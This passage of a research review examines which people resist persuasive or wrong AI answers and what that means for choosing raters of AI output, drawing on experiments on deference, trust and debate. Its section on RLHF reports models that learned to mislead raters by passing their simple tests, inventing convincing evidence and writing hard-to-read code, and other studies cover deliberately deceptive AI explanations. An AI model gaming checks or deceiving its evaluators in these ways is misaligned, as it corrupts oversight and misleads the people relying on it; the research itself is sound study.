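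| Following wrong advice after consulting, Study 1 | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Following wrong advice instead of rejecting it and solving the problem, all studies | 0.46 | 0.37 |

In Study 1, people with a high need for cognition opened the chat less often and did better when the assistant was wrong. Once they had consulted it, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong advice, although people with high fluid intelligence were. Taken at face value, the odds ratio of 0.23 for fluid intelligence would cut the share of wrong advice that people follow from 80% to about 48%. Need for cognition would cut it to 74%, but the margin of error runs from 59% to 86%. Study 1 therefore leaves open whether need for cognition helps people who have already read a wrong answer.

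In Study 2, with 485 participants, neither need for cognition (p = .16) nor fluid intelligence (p = .48) predicted whether people followed the assistant's advice after consulting it. But this analysis counted right and wrong advice together. Someone who accepted more of the right answers and rejected more of the wrong ones could follow the same amount of advice overall, so the result is weak evidence about whether either trait helps people tell good advice from bad. Participants who used the assistant once or never had a higher average need for cognition than regular users (3.57 against 3.36) and almost the same fluid intelligence (6.16 against 6.12 on a 13-item test). This fits the idea that need for cognition affects whether people consult an AI at all.

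Shaw and Nave pool the data from all their experiments and look only at problems where people consulted the assistant and it was wrong. Participants gave its answer on 73.2% of these problems, rejected it and answered correctly on 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly on 7.1%. Excluding that last group, the average person followed the wrong advice about 79% of the time. Need for cognition did matter here. The odds ratios in the last row of the table imply a rate of about 63% for someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, and 58% for someone equally far above average in fluid intelligence.

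This is better evidence than the separate studies provide, because it draws on more data and the Study 1 estimate was too imprecise to contradict it. It also counts only correct answers, so people can't do well just by being stubborn. Another pooled result is less useful for choosing raters. Accuracy differed less between right and wrong advice among people with a high need for cognition (odds ratio 0.83) or high fluid intelligence (0.69). A smaller difference means that the assistant had less influence, whether helpful or harmful, so this result measures resistance to good and bad advice alike. A person who never opened the chat would show no difference.

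Even the best of these results call for caution, for two reasons. First, participants chose when to consult the assistant. If people who like thinking asked for help only when they were stuck, their consulted problems were the hard ones, and the data would understate how well they do when they have to read every answer. Second, the choice of task probably overstates how well they do, because trick problems reward exactly the abilities in question. A person who works through the bat-and-ball sum can prove that the assistant is wrong. In the terms of the elaboration likelihood model, the assistant's wrong arguments were weak because they failed when checked. A misleading legal summary would be harder to check.

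In an older experiment, people with a high need for cognition did about as badly as those with a low need when they could not avoid seeing the AI's wrong answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it was wrong about the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For those meals, people working without the AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. When the wrong suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately, people with a high need for cognition found it 8% of the time and those with a low need 9%.

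Across all the meals, the high scorers identified the right ingredient 66% of the time, against 45% for the other group. The two groups did equally badly when the AI was wrong, so the whole advantage came from the high scorers making better use of its advice when it was right.

Buçinca and colleagues also tried designs that prompted people to think before reading the AI's suggestion. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the AI's answer. These designs helped people find the right ingredient whatever their need for cognition. Those with a high need found it in 29% of the misread meals and those with a low need in 26%. On the full task, which also required the best replacement, only the high scorers improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. A taste for thinking may therefore help raters only when something prompts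 them to use it.

Fluid intelligence also predicted how people's attitudes changed after a news item misinformed them and was then corrected, while need for cognition did not (Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues, 2024, *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*). The two experiments had 355 and 725 participants. Neither involved AI, but accepting sound corrections is part of discernment.

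### Making it worth a person's while to check

The conditions people work in can matter as much as their traits. In Study 3, which had 450 online participants, Shaw and Nave offered some of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. The others received no bonus or feedback.

| After consulting the assistant | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
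|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Information per decision, if half the advice is right | 0.01 bits | 0.12 bits |

The last two rows are approximate because they come from applying the earlier formulas to group averages. People rejected twice as much wrong advice while accepting slightly more of the right advice, so they got better at telling the two apart rather than just becoming more suspicious. In the pooled analysis, the bonus and feedback together had an odds ratio of 0.38 for following wrong advice instead of rejecting it and solving the problem, about the same as for a one-standard-deviation increase in fluid intelligence.

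Hurrying people had the opposite effect. In Study 2, a 30-second limit per problem lowered the accuracy of people working without the assistant from 46.9% to 32.6%. In the pooled analysis, the time limit roughly tripled the odds of following wrong advice (odds ratio 3.19, with a very wide margin of error). A developer who selects thoughtful raters but pays them by the item, with no penalty for mistakes, could lose much of the benefit of selecting them.

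Because participants in Study 3 received the bonus and the feedback together, we can't tell which helped. Feedback may account for most of the improvement, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that accuracy payments alone recovered only part of what people lost by relying on AI. But feedback is harder to give raters than a bonus, because a developer can tell them whether they were right only on gold items, and nobody knows whether the extra care would carry over to other items. Even with both the bonus and the feedback, Study 3 participants followed 57.7% of the wrong advice they read.

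### Cognitive reflection and the false fact-checker

Shaw and Nave used reflection problems as the task, so their experiments don't show whether people's scores on such problems predict who will fall for an AI's argument about something else. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, tested that directly, though with GPT-3, which is now several generations old. They showed each of 1,192 Americans 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, and asked how true each seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. For some participants, the label came with an explanation. About half the labels were wrong.

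When the explanations were honest, participants gave false headlines an average rating of 1.61 and true ones 3.77. When the explanations were deceptive, they gave false headlines 2.64 and true ones 2.36, so they found the false headlines slightly more believable than the true ones.

At the end, participants answered three cognitive reflection problems drawn at random from a longer test. Their scores did not significantly change the effect of deceptive labels, with or without an explanation. Added together, the published coefficients imply that after a deceptive explanation, compared with people of average cognitive reflection, those one standard deviation higher rated false headlines about 0.05 points lower and true ones about 0.01 points higher. The explanations themselves shifted ratings by more than a point. Yet Hubeny and colleagues found that people with high reflection scores were better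 at telling true statements from false ones when they saw no AI arguments. Either the AI's explanations cancelled that advantage or the experiment was too imprecise to detect it.

Danry and colleagues suggest several reasons, including deference to an AI that presents itself as a fact-checker. Another is that people with high reflection scores may already judge headlines about as well as they can, which leaves little room for explanations to prompt more reflection. This ceiling effect doesn't explain the result for deceptive explanations very well, because when the average participant rates false headlines above true ones, a more reflective person has plenty of room to do better.

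The measurement is a more likely explanation. A three-item score can take only four values, and it can depend heavily on which items a person happens to draw. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) reports results from a different sample that answered five reflection items, where 90.0% of people solved the easiest item and 8.4% solved the hardest. Someone of average ability would be expected to get about two of the three easiest items right, but only about one of the three hardest. Many people have also seen the classic problems before. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) lists this overexposure among the reasons for developing a new measure, since a person who remembers the correct answer has no tempting wrong answer to override.

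A standard formula shows what a short test costs. If the answers to any two items have a correlation of r, a test with k items has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. If we assume that r is 0.25, which is reasonable, a three-item test has a reliability of 0.50 and a seven-item test 0.70. An unreliable test weakens every correlation, multiplying it by the square root of the test's reliability, so a true correlation of 0.20 between reflection and discernment would appear as 0.14 with three items. Detecting it would take about twice as many participants as with a perfect measure. The null result is therefore evidence against a large protective effect, but it does not rule out a modest one.

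In the same experiment, participants rated how much they knew about the topic of each headline. Deceptive AI explanations removed most of the benefit of feeling knowledgeable, but did not make people who felt knowledgeable more gullible than everyone else. When the AI gave only a deceptive label, people one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge rated false headlines 0.16 points lower than average. When it also gave a deceptive explanation, they rated them 0.05 points lower. Danry and colleagues report that higher self-rated knowledge went with more belief in false headlines when the AI gave deceptive explanations, and suggest overconfidence as a cause, but their coefficient (0.18, p = .02) describes how explanations changed the effect of knowledge. The effect was not significant for trivia.

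Participants did respond to the quality of the reasoning. The researchers had sorted the explanations by whether their claims, if true, would support the verdict. Deceptive explanations that failed this test were about a third of a point less effective at making people believe false headlines. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this for weak arguments, and GPT-3 produced many of them. One explanation cited an honour for the immunologist Anthony Fauci's research to support a false report that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Current models make fewer such mistakes, so careful readers have fewer flaws to find.

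Few studies have tested whether cognitive reflection protects people from persuasion by current models. A useful study would need a reflection test with more than three items, in unfamiliar wording, and so would a developer who wants to hire raters by their scores. On a three-item test with a reliability of 0.50, half the variation in applicants' scores is noise, so a cut-off would reject many reflective people and admit others who were lucky.

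## Are people who trust AI easier to persuade?

Trusting AI probably makes people somewhat easier to persuade, but the effect seems modest, and large studies of it have had conflicting results. It also applies to right arguments as well as wrong ones. The question matters to a developer who wants cautious raters, because asking applicants how much they trust AI takes only a few minutes and could replace the trick problems.

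### Who feels persuaded

The strongest claim that people who trust AI are easier to persuade comes from *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). It reports on Talk2AI, a project in which 770 Italian adults each had four conversations with a language model, a week apart. Each participant discussed the same topic every time, either climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Before each conversation, they answered eight questions about their trust in language models and completed short questionnaires on need for cognition and personality. Afterwards, they used a slider that ran up to 100 to rate how much the conversation had changed their view.

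Trust in AI was the strongest predictor of how much change people reported on a slider. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change.

The researchers predicted each answer from dozens of factors, including the person's traits and age, the topic, the AI model and the emotional tone of the conversation. Together, these factors account for about 17% of the variation in answers (marginal R² = 0.174), and trust contributes only part of that. Some people tend to report a lot of change every week and others very little, for reasons the factors don't capture. These stable differences account for another 38%, bringing the total to about 55% (conditional R² = 0.554). The remaining 45% comes from everything else, such as changes from week to week. Even a machine-learning model that could pick up more complicated patterns typically missed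 a person's answer by about 25 points.

The 38% could mean that some people are much easier to persuade than others, but it could also reflect how people use sliders. Answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. A person who favours high numbers would report both more trust and more change of opinion without being easier to persuade. If such habits accounted for 20% of the variation in each measure, the two would correlate at 0.20 even if trust had no effect.

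The personality results are even weaker, because the questionnaire had only two questions for each trait. Two questions with a correlation of 0.25 have a reliability of 0.40 by the formula given earlier. Agreeable people may also tell researchers that a conversation changed their minds just to be polite.

Carrillo and colleagues interpret the slider as measuring how much participants felt influenced, rather than a lasting change of belief. When participants rated how strongly they held their original position, most stayed near where they had started. The study may therefore be better evidence of who feels persuaded than of whose beliefs change.

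Talk2AI also had no control group, so nobody knows how much change people would have reported after chatting about a different topic. Of the 2,545 people invited, 814 completed all four conversations, and those who dislike chatbots may have stayed away. Their absence needn't have created a false link between trust and persuasion, and might even have weakened a real one, but it makes the results a poor guide to people who distrust AI. A correlation with trust can't support the title's claim that models can persuade "only" susceptible people, because it doesn't show that nobody else is persuaded.

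### The least trusting people moved too

A better test measures beliefs before and after the conversation. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) did this with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, and rated it again. The model argued against the theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated subject with a control group. The arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second.

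The researchers then checked whether the effect depended on age, education, politics, religiosity, familiarity with generative AI and several other traits. Only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions were consistently associated with a larger effect. This result comes from a stronger design and supports Talk2AI's main finding, so slider habits are unlikely to fully explain that finding.

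Even the people with the least trust in AI changed their minds. Their median estimated fall was 9.8 points, roughly 30% smaller than the average of about 14 across the two experiments. In the most resistant group of any kind, the estimated fall was still 6.6 points. These results contradict the claim that only susceptible people can be persuaded.

The model was also arguing against conspiracy theories, so the more trusting participants ended up with more accurate beliefs. A developer who screened out people with high trust in AI would have removed the participants who learned the most from good evidence.

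Trust can also be a result of persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, but slightly more in the group the model had misled (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). In Talk2AI, participants answered the trust questions again before each weekly conversation, so their later scores may partly reflect how persuasive they had found the earlier conversations.

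### Two studies that found no effect of trust

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) preregistered their test, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. Before answering, participants either discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes or had no conversation. Some models had instructions to argue for one side, while others just discussed the topic.

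Only the models instructed to argue changed people's views. The researchers tested whether the effect depended on trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics or the range of news people followed. None of the five traits was significant after a statistical correction, which is needed because some traits will look important by chance when many are tested. Belief in neutrality and political interest showed hints of an effect, but the direction of each was reversed between the models that argued and those that didn't, and Aldahoul and colleagues treat both as noise.

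The experiment could still have missed a modest effect of trust. For models that argued a side, the estimate for perceived neutrality was an odds ratio of 1.26 per standard deviation (p = .07). Based on these numbers, the estimate would have had to be about 1.3 to be significant, even before the correction. Switching a model from arguing one side to the other multiplied the odds of a given answer by about 3.3. If the estimate for trust was as precise as the one for perceived neutrality, one standard deviation of trust could have changed the persuasive effect by about a fifth (ln 1.3 / ln 3.3 = 0.22) without being detected. In the conspiracy experiments, people at the bottom of the trust scale moved about 30% less than average, and their trust was probably more than one standard deviation below the average, so the two results may well be compatible.

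The other null result is much less precise. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, studied 274 Americans. About half played LLMimic, a tutorial in which they acted out the training of a language model, and the others watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to persuade each participant to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause or book a featured hotel. No real money changed hands.

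Neither trust in AI nor AI literacy (self-rated understanding of AI and skill in using it) predicted who was persuaded. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of being persuaded by 1.12, but the margin of error ran from 0.90 to 1.39. For two people three points apart, the more trusting one could have anywhere from 27% lower odds to 2.7 times the odds. The outcome also depended on generosity and taste in hotels, which matter little when a rater checks whether an answer is right.

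Trust questionnaires may also combine attitudes that have opposite relationships with persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured emotional trust in an AI separately from trust in its competence. Both predicted how people's confidence shifted after talking to it, almost equally strongly but in opposite directions (−0.200 and 0.196). A questionnaire that added the two could show no link with persuasion even though each part had one. Agreeable people scored higher on both kinds of trust, so Talk2AI's results for agreeableness and trust may overlap.

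### Does it help to know about AI?

A rater who understands how language models work, or who has often seen them make mistakes, might be warier of them. *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that knowledge and experience had opposite effects. In the study, 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek-V3. The chatbot mostly presented the scientific evidence that such food is safe, and average attitudes toward it became more favorable, rising from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale.

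People who reported more experience with AI changed their attitudes less. Self-reported knowledge of AI made no clear difference overall, but among the 556 participants who were most worried about the risks, those who said they knew more about AI changed their attitudes more. Xi and colleagues suggest that knowledge makes people more receptive, whereas people who use AI often learn how it fails.

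The starting points suggest a simpler explanation. The table covers the 556 worried participants. For each measure, it compares people who differed by one point but were otherwise alike.

| One point more of | Difference in attitude before the chat | Change in that difference after the chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI experience | +0.64 | −0.22 |
| AI knowledge | −0.52 | +0.17 |

Experienced users started more favourable to the food and moved less, while people who claimed more knowledge started less favourable and moved more. In both cases, the initial gap had narrowed by about a third after the conversation. This pattern would also appear if everyone moved part of the way towards a common view, whatever they knew about AI. Every participant talked to the chatbot, so there was no control group to show how much the gaps would have narrowed anyway.

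Other studies give little reason to select raters for their familiarity with AI. Familiarity did not affect persuasion in the political experiment and had no consistent effect in the 2024 conspiracy experiments. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people with higher AI literacy trusted the AI's competence less, but their confidence did not shift differently from other people's.

Teaching people about AI may reduce persuasion more than selecting people who already know about it. The LLMimic tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, although the margin of error was wide. It raised AI literacy scores, but neither those scores nor trust explained the effect. The tutorial made the charity appeal and the hotel recommendation less successful, as well as the request for money without a cause. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to build general resistance without teaching people to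 tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

### Bare answers and full arguments

Trust might matter more when an AI gives an answer without reasons, because the reader has nothing else to go on. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. Let t be how often a person thinks the AI is right on two-choice questions. Let L be the strength of its argument, meaning how many times more likely the person would be to meet such a convincing argument for a right answer than for a wrong one. Then

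odds after reading = odds before reading × t/(1 − t) × L

L is 1 for a bare answer. Suppose two people both start out giving the AI's answer a 40% chance of being right. One thinks the AI is right half the time, and the other thinks it is right 80% of the time.

| | Belief if t = 50% | Belief if t = 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer (L = 1) | 40% | 73% | 33 points |
| Strong argument (L = 10) | 87% | 96% | 9 points |

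A strong argument convinces readers who trust AI and readers who don't, so trust makes little difference. This may have happened in the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues. In the final conversations, when participants were mostly unsure of their own answers, the models persuaded them 81% of the time when the models were right and 78% when they were wrong. With so few participants left unpersuaded, low trust can't have protected many of them.

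The other evidence on factual questions is mixed. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its answers to trick problems, while Danry and colleagues found that people's level of trust did not reliably protect them from deceptive explanations of news headlines.

The formula also omits the fact that a full argument often rests on claims the reader has to take on trust. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, the models made an average of 35 claims per conversation. When the model without safeguards promoted a theory, more than a quarter of its checkable claims about that theory were false. An invented document is strong evidence only to someone who believes it exists, so for arguments of this kind L depends on trust. This could explain why trust mattered in disputes about conspiracy theories, which depend on facts, but had no detectable effect in debates about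 tax or policing, where values count for more. If so, whether readers can check an argument matters more than its length. Testing this would require an experiment that varied both.

Some experiments use the same chatbot but change what people believe about the source. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026), people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their belief in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by nearly twice as much when they thought it was a person. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello et al., 2025) found no meaningful difference in a similar experiment that wasn't limited to health. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) suggests that it also doesn't matter which country people think a model comes from.

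Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when a topic affects them personally, and that attitudes to chatbots may have worsened between the two studies. Another possible reason is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Everyone left in that group had wrongly accepted that they were talking to a person, and may have been more trusting in general. The excluded participants had similar starting beliefs, age and education to the rest, but the researchers could not compare how easily each group would have changed its mind.

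### Distrust blocks right answers too

The evidence so far concerns how much people change their views, but raters should change theirs only when the argument is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) induced distrust and measured how it affected people's response to sound arguments. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to persuade participants of the economists' position.

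The warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. Of the participants who read it, 22.1% abandoned their mistaken view completely, compared with 34.4% of those who didn't. The warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. They used this extra effort to defend a mistake, although enjoying argument or putting effort into it is usually a good sign in a rater. The warning worked about equally well whether or not people already trusted AI.

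The study included no wrong arguments, so it can't show whether the warning affected discernment. Suppose that wrong arguments would have persuaded 20% of unwarned participants, and that the warning only made people stricter, leaving their d′ unchanged. In the study, the warning lowered the z-score for accepting right arguments from −0.40 to −0.77. The same shift would reduce acceptance of wrong arguments from 20% to about 11%. A developer who looked only at wrong arguments would see the error rate nearly halve. Yet if half the arguments were right, the share of correct responses would fall from 57% to 55%, because people would also reject more of the right arguments.

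Distrust can still help where people accept AI answers too readily, as it did in *Bias in the Loop*. Whether a distrustful rater does better than a trusting one therefore depends on how often the model is right and how readily the other raters accept its answers, and both can change with the next model. When raters compare two answers, usually both written by AI models, distrust helps only if it prompts the rater to check them.

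## Are people who rate AI answers misled, and do some raters do better?

Persuasive wrong answers also mislead raters, including experienced ones who earn more for being right. Individual scores vary widely, but most studies collect so few judgements from each person that luck could explain much of the variation. In most of the persuasion experiments, people were forming their own opinions, whereas a rater has to decide whether someone else's answer is good, often under time pressure.

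### What happens when training rewards approval

The clearest demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), though its models were small even at the time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write Python programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People checked both models' output from before and after RLHF.

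Thirty-five raters from the freelance site Upwork judged answers to the questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. All were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Raters judging the questions earned $3 for each one they got right and $1.50 otherwise.

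The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The researchers rewarded programs for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that raters relied on a few simple tests.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
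|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit the imitated verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Answers that fit Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs that passed simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. The last column is the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated on items the model got wrong both before and after training.

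Raters might simply have become more lenient, but the figures suggest otherwise. Suppose that correctness did not change at all. Each extra wrong output that raters approve then adds one approval and one error, while each extra right output adds an approval and removes an error. Per 100 outputs,

extra wrong outputs approved = (rise in approval + rise in errors) / 2

extra right outputs approved = (rise in approval − rise in errors) / 2

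For programs, this gives about 14 more wrong outputs approved and no more right ones. For questions, it gives 11 more wrong answers approved and 5 fewer right ones with the imitated verdicts, and 8 more wrong and 1 more right with Chatbot Arena. If the raters had only become more lenient, they would also have approved more right outputs. They had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, even though only the model had changed.

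Extra effort didn't protect the raters, because careful checking is less useful against a model that has learned to pass the checks people make. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's code was also harder to read, which made raters rely more on tests. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

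The design may have exaggerated the effect. The passages would take most people about 15 minutes to read, but raters had only three. The paper lists the question, options, answer and argument as inputs to the reward model that imitated verdicts, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can only reward an argument for how it sounds. Rewarding true correctness instead improved correctness and raised the false-positive rate far less, so the flawed reward seems to have taught the model to mislead. In the later experiments described below, one-sided arguments also misled people, but those experiments don't repeat the comparison before and after training.

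### Were some of the raters immune?

Wen and colleagues found that error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71% with the imitated verdicts, 76% with Chatbot Arena and 90% in programming.

The remaining quarter or so of the question raters may not be better people for a developer to hire, because luck alone could explain their results. If one rater judged each of the 250 outputs from each model, a rater saw only about seven outputs per model. With seven outputs before and seven after, more than a third of raters would show no increase by chance, even if every rater's true error rate had risen from 42.9% to 58.5%. The actual share was 29%.

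Wen and colleagues had also screened these raters. They hired 45 people for the questions, gave each ten practice items, and dropped those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who agreed blindly with the model. The 35 who remained still approved 65–70% of the wrong answers from the trained models. Nobody knows how the ten rejected people would have done. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study how the results depend on raters' ability.

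### Judges who hear one side or both

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Consultancy is closer to ordinary rating, because nobody points out what the adviser left out.

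*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, as debaters and judges. The debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read, using short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges chose it 40% of the time.

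Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) set a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, doing the arguing. Their 21 judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

Both papers report on individual judges. In the New York experiment, the two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, and the top half of judges were right at least 90% of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain all of this. If the two best judges split their 36 debates evenly, each judged 18. If every judge had a true accuracy of 84%, someone who judged 18 debates would have about a 4% chance of a perfect score. At most eight people could have judged that many of the 154 debates, and the chance that two or more of them would get perfect scores is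 also about 4%.

The evidence from Khan and colleagues is harder to interpret. Judges' accuracy varied most when a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer, which is the case that matters most for choosing raters. It varied much less when the consultant was right, and less in debates. But each judge gave only about 45 verdicts, about 11 of them after hearing a consultant argue for the wrong answer. A judge whose true accuracy was 70% would usually get between 5 and 10 of those 11 right, so equally good judges could easily score from 45% to 91%. Chance would also produce a narrower spread in debates, where each judge gave twice as many verdicts and most were right.

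A developer needs to know whether judges who do well on one batch of verdicts will also do well on the next. Suppose judges' true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, so that about two thirds of them fall between 62% and 78%. With 11 verdicts per batch, scores on the two batches would correlate at only about 0.25. A correlation of 0.75 would require about 100 verdicts per batch.

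Khan and colleagues offer a hint that some people are reliably better judges. They began with 30 judges and removed those whose verdicts agreed least with the consensus or whose written explanations were poor. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. This doesn't show that judges who did well in the trial also did well in the main test. Agreement would also be a poor guide on questions where the same argument fools most people.

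### What the judges got wrong

Some mistakes have little to do with gullibility. Khan and colleagues read every wrong verdict and recorded its causes, sometimes more than one. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get a crucial piece of evidence from the consultant. In only 14%, the judge went along with a wrong consultant despite having no plausible evidence, and in 11%, the judge was inattentive. More suspicion might have prevented the mistakes in the 14%, but it would not have given judges the quotations they were missing in other cases.

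Inattention mattered more in debates, where it contributed to 25% of the mistakes. The most common problem, found in 67% of them, was that the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations. In the New York debates, 38% of mistakes involved a judge who missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could reply. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round, which would help every judge and wouldn't require selecting them.

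Combining judges also helped. Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that different judges placed in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. This raised accuracy in debates from 88% to 95–98%, so the judges' mistakes must have been partly independent. But each judge had read a different transcript for the same question, so the improvement could come from averaging over stronger and weaker arguments as well as over people. The researchers leave open how much each contributed.

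### Choosing judges for what they believe

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in this group on how people differ. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views from 650 candidates. These judges assessed claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The model acted either as a single consultant, which was right half the time, or as two debaters.

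Their results by group make it possible to work out how often each group ended up giving the consultant's answer.

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a right consultant's answer | 86% | 82% |
| Gave a wrong consultant's answer | 71% | 53% |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Correct after a consultancy | 56% | 64% |
| Correct after a debate | 71% | 69% |

The sceptics resisted wrong consultants far more often than mainstream judges did, and right ones only slightly more often, so they were more discerning as well as more resistant. This was true even though they were slightly less accurate than the mainstream judges before hearing the consultant (59% against 63%). The gap was clearest when a judge started with the right answer and a wrong consultant argued against it. Mainstream judges gave up the right answer 61% of the time and sceptics 39%.

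This is weak evidence for hiring sceptics. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person, there was no reliable difference in accuracy between the groups after consultancies (p = .11). The researchers also chose people for their strong views on the subject they were judging, so the result may not apply to sceptics who rate answers on tax or chemistry. The difference disappeared in debates, so the advantage, if real, may depend on hearing only one side.

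In the consultancies, confidence mostly made judges less likely to change their answers, whether right or wrong. Judges who began with low confidence abandoned 41% of their right answers and 54% of their wrong ones, while those who began with high confidence abandoned 27% and 42%. The gap between the rates for right and wrong answers grew only from 13 to 15 points. In the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, confident people were better at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

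### Persuasive explanations and rhetorical style

Two experiments from 2026 varied how an AI system presented its answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

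The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, but the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. They therefore moved the threshold and may have reduced discernment.

About 27% of participants were more accurate than the AI, but they may not have been unusually good judges, because beating it over 20 trials takes little skill. About 30% of the AI's predictions were wrong, so someone who departed from them just once, at random, would beat it about 30% of the time. The share of participants who beat it was 30–31% with no explanation or a neutral one and 23–24% with persuasive ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

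In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested eight styles of advice on 98 people, who judged whether 40 claims were true. The researchers wrote the advice themselves. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 21.6 percentage points. People most liked the style that added distracting context, but its gain of 10.3 points was not statistically significant. A reward model trained on those preferences would favour the distracting style over step-by-step reasoning.

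People also disagreed about which style was best. Agreement between their rankings was 0.23 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The choice of raters could therefore change which style a model learns, though the study does not show whether the people who preferred the more useful styles were better judges.

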